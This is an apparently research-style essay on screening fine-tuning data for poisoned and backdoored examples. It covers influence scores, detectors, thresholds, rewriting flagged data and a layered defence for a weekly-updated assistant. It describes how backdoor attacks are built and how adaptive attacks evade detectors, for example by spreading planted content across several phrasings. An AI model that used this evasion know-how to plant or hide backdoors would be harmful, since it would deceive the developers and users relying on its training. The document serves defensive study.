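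The team tested this with linear classifiers on features from a pre-trained image network. They picked 50 training images at random and tried to make each of them the most influential in the dataset. Across three datasets, they succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images while accuracy fell by no more than 3 points. Allowing a larger loss of accuracy raised the success rate to between 85% and 94%.

Not every image could reach the top, which led Yadav and colleagues to prove a theorem about logistic regression. For any number $k$, there exist a training set, a test set and a training example such that no logistic regression model can put the example among the $k$ most influential. The proof constructs one such case, so it doesn't show how common these examples are in real data. The theorem is also about raising a score by changing the model, so it doesn't rule out a poison getting a low score.

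A second, even simpler attack multiplies all the weights of a logistic regression by the same positive number. This leaves every predicted class unchanged but alters the model's confidence, and therefore the size of the gradients. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 for one example and 0.6 for another. Each gradient is scaled by one minus that probability, or 0.2 and 0.4, so the second example counts twice as much if their features are alike. Doubling the weights changes these factors to 0.06 and 0.31, and the second example then counts about five times as much. The scores also depend on the Hessian, which changes too. When Yadav and colleagues used the altered scores to reweight data for a fairer model, a standard measure of unfairness differed by up to 16% from the result without manipulation.

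For the weekly assistant, this kind of adversary would be an insider or a supplier. A company that scores its data with someone else's model relies on that model's gradients as well as its accuracy, and an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal a problem with the gradients. Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof that the model was trained honestly, or a check that it is at a minimum of its loss. A large language model would normally fail the second check even if it was trained honestly.

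### What hiding costs the attacker

Tests of two 2026 detectors that don't compute influence scores help to show whether an attack must become weaker to avoid detection. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters pairs of images and texts before training. It starts from the same argument as Hammoudeh and Lowd, that a small set of poisons needs a strong combined influence, and looks for traces that this influence should leave in the data. It uses fixed public models to compare each example's neighbours among the images with its neighbours among the texts. It also looks for repeated phrases and checks whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its image better. It needs no gradients from the model that the developer will train.

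TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples across 19 attacks that had not adapted to it. Li and colleagues then weakened five attacks while keeping the number of poisons fixed. The stronger the attack, the further its poisons were from clean data on TraceGuard's measures, as the central argument predicts.

They then gave attackers full knowledge of the filter and let them change the images, the wording of the texts or both. The results varied:

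- For BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack, changing only the wording did not help, because TraceGuard still removed all the poisons. Changing both images and wording cut the share it removed to 1%. But the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 87.40% to 8.07%, so the attacker had hidden an attack that no longer worked well.
- For the Text-Guided Backdoor, using two alternative wordings cut the share of poisons removed from 100% to 12.67%. The attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

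The second case shows that an attacker can avoid this filter and keep a useful attack. The original attack succeeded 31% of the time in a single training run without any filter, so the adapted attack may have lost strength. Even so, a success rate ten times higher after filtering is a failure of the defence.

Two other TraceGuard results further weaken the central argument. TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poisons at all four tested rates below 5%, even though each poison should need more influence when there are fewer of them. This is probably because TraceGuard looks for repeated patterns, and a smaller attack contains less repetition. With another attack, ToxicTextCLIP, it removed 91% of the poisons, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test, removing only the detected poisons left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of them cut it to 1.55%. The few remaining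 poisons were enough for the attack to work, so removing most of the poisons does not always make a model safe.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, check a language model after fine-tuning. They look for attacks that make a model insert chosen content, such as a name or a sentence, whenever it does a particular task, with no trigger word. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original in two stages:

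1. Rank 141 candidate tasks by how much the two models' predictions for the next word differ, and keep the top three.
2. Sample answers on those tasks and look for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the original's.

The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 to 50 poisons. The method reported the right task for 56 of these models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. Detection closely followed attack strength, partly because the method and the definition of a successful attack both count how often the planted content appears.

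The team then tried 12 adaptive attacks that expressed the content in several ways, so that no single phrase would recur too often. All 12 were weaker than the originals. Only two succeeded at least 60% of the time, and the method caught both. But an earlier attack that rotated through five names for the same thing also succeeded more than 60% of the time, counting any of the five as a success. The method missed it because no single name reached the threshold. The method also missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds", because the original model already used that word in the same task.

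These cases suggest that a poison is harder to hide when the detector measures something the attack requires than when it measures only one way of achieving the goal. The attacker with five names did not need any particular name to appear often. An influence score against a single phrasing of a harmful answer could have the same weakness, and a target set with several phrasings would make it harder to exploit. But because influence scores measure an effect on the model, they may be harder to evade than a count of repeated words.

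### Missing the attacker's target

Sun and colleagues also removed the poisoned task from the list of candidates and reran the method on all 108 models. It classified 100 as clean and reported the wrong task for the other eight. The attacks were unchanged, and many were strong, but the method no longer had any questions that would reveal the planted behaviour.

An influence-based screen could fail in the same way if its target set lacked the planted behaviour. The attacker would only need to choose a behaviour the company had not thought to include, and could do this without knowing anything about gradients.

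Planted behaviour sometimes spreads beyond its intended task. In all eight models with a wrong report, the attack had spread to other tasks, and the phrase that the method found was the planted content, part of it or something from the same category. Of the 108 models, 23 produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers on some task other than the intended one. A broad target set might therefore pick up some poisons whose intended behaviour it doesn't contain. It would have much less to find if an attack stayed within one narrow task or appeared only with a rare trigger.

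## Turning a score into a decision about an update

A company that ranks candidate training examples by score still has to decide how many to drop. Suppose a screen scores one million candidates, 100 of which are poisons, and flags 90% of the poisons and 1% of the other examples. It flags 90 poisons and 9,999 good examples, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged examples is a poison, and it misses the other ten poisons.

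A screen with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag far more good examples than poisons, because good examples outnumber poisons by almost 10,000 to one. For half of the flagged examples to be poisons, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one good example in 11,000.

Dropping everything the screen flags may still be acceptable. The company would lose about 111 good examples for each poisoned one it removes, which is worthwhile if the poisoned example does more damage than losing the good ones. Large datasets can usually lose that many examples without much harm. When Reddy and colleagues removed a random 20% of Tulu 3 and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rest, the model's scores on six capability tests moved by less than two points. False alarms are a problem mainly when people have to read the flagged examples, or when the good examples among them are hard to replace.

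### Why precision falls as datasets grow

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained a trigger followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one.

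The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

If attackers need the same number of poisons whatever the size of the dataset, a screen with fixed error rates becomes less precise as the data grows. The table assumes 100 poisons and the same screen as before:

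| Candidates | Poisons flagged | Good examples flagged | Share of flagged examples that are poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |

If attackers needed a fixed share of the data instead, the last column would be the same in every row. The company loses 1% of its good data in each case, so automatic removal is no more harmful for a large dataset than for a small one. But at two minutes per example, a person would need about 6 hours to review everything the screen flags in the smallest dataset and 336 hours in the one with a million candidates.

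The screen doesn't have to catch every poisoned example, since 100 were too few to work in the pretraining tests. If it catches 90%, an attacker who needs 250 in the training data has to supply about 2,500. That would be hard for someone who controls a few accounts, but it is only 0.25% of a million candidates. The company also can't know how many missed examples would be harmless, because the number an attacker needs depends on the behaviour. For example, ten obedient-agent conversations were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests.

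### What changes when the update is small

In a week with 50 poisons among 10,000 conversations, the same screen flags 45 of the poisons and about 100 good conversations. Almost a third of the flagged conversations are poisons, and one person could read all 145 in a day.

But most weeks probably contain no attack, so every flag in those weeks is a false alarm. If an attack comes in one week out of fifty, the screen flags 45 poisons and about 5,000 good conversations over the fifty weeks. Poisons make up 0.9% of the flags, the same share as for the dataset of a million.

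The weekly schedule still helps because the poisons arrive together. If false alarms are independent, their number typically varies by about 10 from week to week, so a jump from 100 flags to 145 is a clear warning. An attacker who sends five poisons a week would add only four or five flags, too few to notice.

The company can't count on later weeks of clean data to undo an attack. Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisons into earlier batches. They also found that attacks needed more poisons when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data. This effect gives the weekly assistant little protection, because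 their poisoned batches were at least 10% poison, while 50 poisoned conversations in an update of 10,000 is 0.5%.

### Where to cut

The simplest rule is to drop a fixed share of the candidates, such as the top 1%. It uses only the order of the scores, so the company doesn't have to know what a particular value means. But it drops 100 conversations whether the week's data is clean or contains 300 poisons, so the number dropped gives no warning of an attack. The right share is also hard to know in advance. Reddy and colleagues had to train a small Llama model at several settings to find that 20% worked best, and the best share for another model or target set could be quite different.

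A fixed threshold drops every candidate that scores above it, so it drops more candidates during an attack. However, the scale of the scores changes with the weights. Luo and colleagues point out that the target gradient, the Hessian and the training example's gradient all differ between checkpoints, so the sizes of scores from two checkpoints are not directly comparable. A threshold of 0.05 that worked last week could flag nothing this week, or half the data.

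A company can reset the threshold for every update by using the current weights to score 5,000 conversations it trusts, then flagging any candidate that scores above 99.9% of them. That should produce about ten false alarms among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The estimate would be rough, because only five trusted conversations score above the threshold. It would also be wrong if the trusted conversations differed from the candidates in length or layout, since influence scores depend on both.

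Human review works best for planted poisons, because a reader who sees the same strange link in forty flagged conversations will recognise an attack. It works badly for examples like those in Alpaca, which look harmless even to someone who knows that training on them weakens safety. The company has to either drop a share of such data automatically, based on the scores, or keep the data and accept the weaker safety. It is therefore sensible to combine a small automatic cut to limit gradual loss of safety with a calibrated threshold and human review to catch attacks.

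### Losing unusual but useful data

A cut that removes 20% of a dataset can remove a much larger share of its smaller parts. Reddy and colleagues' filter removed 54% of the Tulu 3 examples with hard-coded answers, 32% of a collection called No Robots, and 36% of a group made up of OASST1 and several very small collections, but only 8% of one large collection of maths problems. Their language-model judge removed similar shares of most parts, but 87.5% of the examples with hard-coded answers.

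Average scores on common benchmarks may not reveal such losses. If a model learns its own name or its developer's policies only from hard-coded answers, losing half of those answers could matter a great deal without changing its maths score. Unusual examples are also more likely to get extreme influence scores, because a model predicts them badly and their gradients are large.

The company could limit how much the screen removes from any one source and have someone read flagged examples from small sources. Reddy and colleagues released a tool that supports part of this by letting users choose what share to remove and which parts of Tulu 3 to filter. It would also help to hold flagged conversations back instead of deleting them, so the company could score them again the following week and return any that no longer look suspicious.

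### Removing, downweighting or rewriting

The company can drop a flagged example, give it less weight in the loss, or keep the user's request and replace the answer. Luo and colleagues compared interventions of these kinds on the same examples and found that changing the answers had much larger effects than reweighting the examples.

They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights on 64,000 examples. They then scored every example with EK-FAC for its effect on abstention, meaning the model's tendency to decline questions that nobody can answer reliably. These were after-training scores. From each end of the ranking they took 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, changed them in one of four ways, and retrained from the same starting model:

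- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight
- replacing each answer with a statement that the model can't answer
- replacing each answer with a statement of willingness to comply

The same changes were applied to random examples for comparison. Because abstention is desirable here, a screen would drop the lowest-scoring examples.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects that often did no better than the same change to random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights, or between 800 and 3,200 examples, didn't produce a consistent pattern. Replacing the answers with abstentions worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

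| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting random examples had a much smaller effect, so the scores did pick out examples where a change matters. The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. After Luo and colleagues rewrote the lowest-scoring examples, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were correct fell from 77.0% to 67.7%.

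They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B only, with refusals of harmful requests as the target. The table shows two of the ten tests. Lower scores on XSTest suggest that the model refuses too many harmless requests.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Safety score on harmful WildJailbreak prompts | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Delete those predicted to weaken refusals | 78.4% | 51.6% |
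| Delete random examples | 76.3% | 60.0% |
| Rewrite those predicted to weaken refusals | 83.1% | 36.8% |
| Rewrite those predicted to strengthen refusals | 88.0% | 25.2% |
| Rewrite random examples | 79.5% | 50.4% |

Deleting the examples that a screen would drop left the model no safer. Reddy and colleagues did see gains from SafeTulu, but they removed 20% of a much larger dataset, and a 5% cut improved their result by only 3 points. Both results make sense if the damage is spread over many examples. After a small cut, the model still learns much the same thing from the remaining data, whereas training on a rewritten example moves it in the opposite direction.

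Luo and colleagues replaced the answer in every selected example with a stock refusal, whether or not the request was harmful, so it isn't surprising that the model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The company could instead replace a flagged answer with the current model's answer to the same request, after checking that it is acceptable. A false alarm would then do little harm, because the conversation would stay in the data with a reasonable answer.

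Planted poisons differ because nothing else in the data teaches the backdoor, so deleting all of them should prevent it. If the screen misses a few, rewriting the ones it catches might work better than deleting them. Suppose it catches 45 of the 50 "blue heron" conversations and the company replaces their answers with ordinary ones. The model then trains on 45 examples in which the phrase has no special effect and 5 in which it leads to the banking link. Luo and colleagues didn't test rewriting against poisons, so this is a guess.

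Downweighting is a doubtful choice for suspected poisons. A poison with half its normal weight still contributes to every training step that would have included it, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of such steps is what matters. Downweighting may be more useful for borderline ordinary data, where the company wants to limit possible damage without losing the example.

### Scoring a batch as a unit

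All of these rules treat candidates one at a time, but an update trains on them together. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, estimate the effect of a whole set of examples. Write $u_i = H^{-1}g_i$ for the weight change that example $i$ calls for, according to the influence function, and $g_q$ for the gradient of the target loss. If the curvature of the target loss is at most $\beta$, one step of size $\eta$ on the set $T$ lowers that loss by at least

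$$\eta\sum_{i\in T} g_q\cdot u_i \;-\; \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{i\in T} u_i \Big\rVert^2$$

The first term adds up the individual influence scores, and the second is a penalty that depends on how the examples relate to one another. If two updates each have length 1, the squared length of their sum is 4 when they are identical, 2 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Near-copies therefore add less than their separate scores suggest.

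The exact formula takes too much computation for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate the gradients using only the last layer. They also split the penalty into several parts and tune each part's weight on separate development tasks.

Min and colleagues tested the method by retraining a model with 50 million weights on many subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens, then comparing the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets. The average Spearman correlation over five benchmarks was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn, the best of the other methods. Without the terms for relations between examples, the correlation fell to 0.086. Preparing the data took about six hours, after which scoring 100,000 subsets took 5 seconds.

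The advantage depends on how much data the developer removes. These are the correlations on one of the benchmarks, a set of science questions:

| Share of data removed | Sum of individual scores | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 5% | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 10% | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 20% | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.503 |

When only 1% of the data was removed, scoring the set as a unit was no better than adding up the examples' individual scores. Scoring sets would therefore help more with a 20% cut than with a screen that drops a hundred conversations out of 10,000. The tests also measured how useful data was for ordinary benchmarks, so they don't show how well the method predicts harm.

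The penalty term might also help a company find groups of poisoned examples, even if no single example has a high score. If fifty poisoned examples each produce the same update of length 1, their combined update has a squared length of 2,500, compared with about 50 for fifty unrelated conversations with updates of the same length. The company could look for groups with unusually large combined updates, but harmless near-copies would also stand out, so somebody would still have to read them.

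### When scores go stale

A score describes a candidate's effect on the weights at the time of scoring, and training on other data can change it. In the insecure-code experiment, one fine-tuning run raised the AUC for Mistral from 0.431 to 0.865, so a ranking from before the run would have been useless afterwards. But that run used the data in question, so a week of mixed conversations should change the gradients less.

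Another rough guide is how well different models' rankings agree. Luo and colleagues ranked the same 64,000 examples with each of their four models. The two OLMo models, two sizes from the same family, shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples and 49.5% of their lowest-scoring ones, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. Agreement between families was weaker, and 12.5% to 15.2% of the examples that the Gemma model ranked lowest were among the highest-ranked for another model. A screen based on one of those two models would drop these examples, while a screen based on the other would keep them. Even so, rewriting examples chosen with the smallest model's ranking generally had much larger effects on the other models than rewriting random ones.

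The weekly assistant's weights before and after one update should be more alike than those of two separately trained models, so last week's ranking would probably still be useful this week. The company has to score new candidates from scratch anyway, so outdated scores matter more for conversations held back from earlier weeks and for a long update that trains on data scored at the start. The company could stop a long update partway and rescore the examples it hasn't used yet.

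To decide how often to recompute scores, the company could rescore 500 randomly chosen old candidates after each update and compare the two rankings. If the new top 50 includes 45 of the old top 50, the old scores are good enough. If it includes only 20, the company should rescore everything. It should check the trusted conversations at the same time, because the scale of the scores can change even if the ranking doesn't.

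### A layered procedure

Souly and colleagues suggest defending at several stages, by filtering data before training and by looking for backdoors in the trained model. The steps below are a proposal for combining defences for the weekly assistant, although each step builds on methods with some published evidence.

1. **Cheap filters.** Run a content classifier over every candidate, remove exact duplicates, look for rare phrases that recur, and limit the number of conversations from any one account. The limit matters because an attacker needs a certain number of poisons, and it forces them to use more accounts.
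2. **Influence scores.** Score the remaining candidates at the current weights, with a separate target set for each kind of harm. Set the thresholds using trusted conversations, and hold back whatever exceeds them. Read the flagged conversations in groups of similar ones.
3. **Trial training.** Fine-tune a copy of the assistant on the candidates that remain, saving checkpoints, and use it to search for poisons that the earlier steps missed.
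4. **Behavioural tests.** Compare the copy with the current assistant on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary tasks. Also give the copy the candidates' own requests, since these may contain a trigger.
5. **Decision.** Update the real weights only if the copy passes. Otherwise, add its harmful answers to the target set, rescore the candidates with the copy's gradients, drop the worst ones and repeat the trial.

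This order reduces the total work because the steps that need more computation come later, when fewer candidates remain. It also lets the company choose how to combine the flags. Suppose the content classifier and the influence screen each catch 90% of the 100 poisons among a million candidates and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Dropping only the examples that both flag removes 81 poisons and about 100 good examples. Dropping everything that either flags removes 99 poisons and about 19,900 good examples. The company could automatically delete the examples that both flag and hold back those that only one flags for review. Real screens tend to make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging refusals of harmful requests, so the actual gain from combining them would be smaller.

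The behavioural tests need about 600 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. More prompts won't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, backdoored models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even when the requests contained a similar phrase.

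Some backdoors will therefore pass every step and be discovered only after release. The company should keep the weights from before each update, along with the conversations used in it and their scores. It can then return to the last good version, trace a bad answer to its sources, and train again without them.
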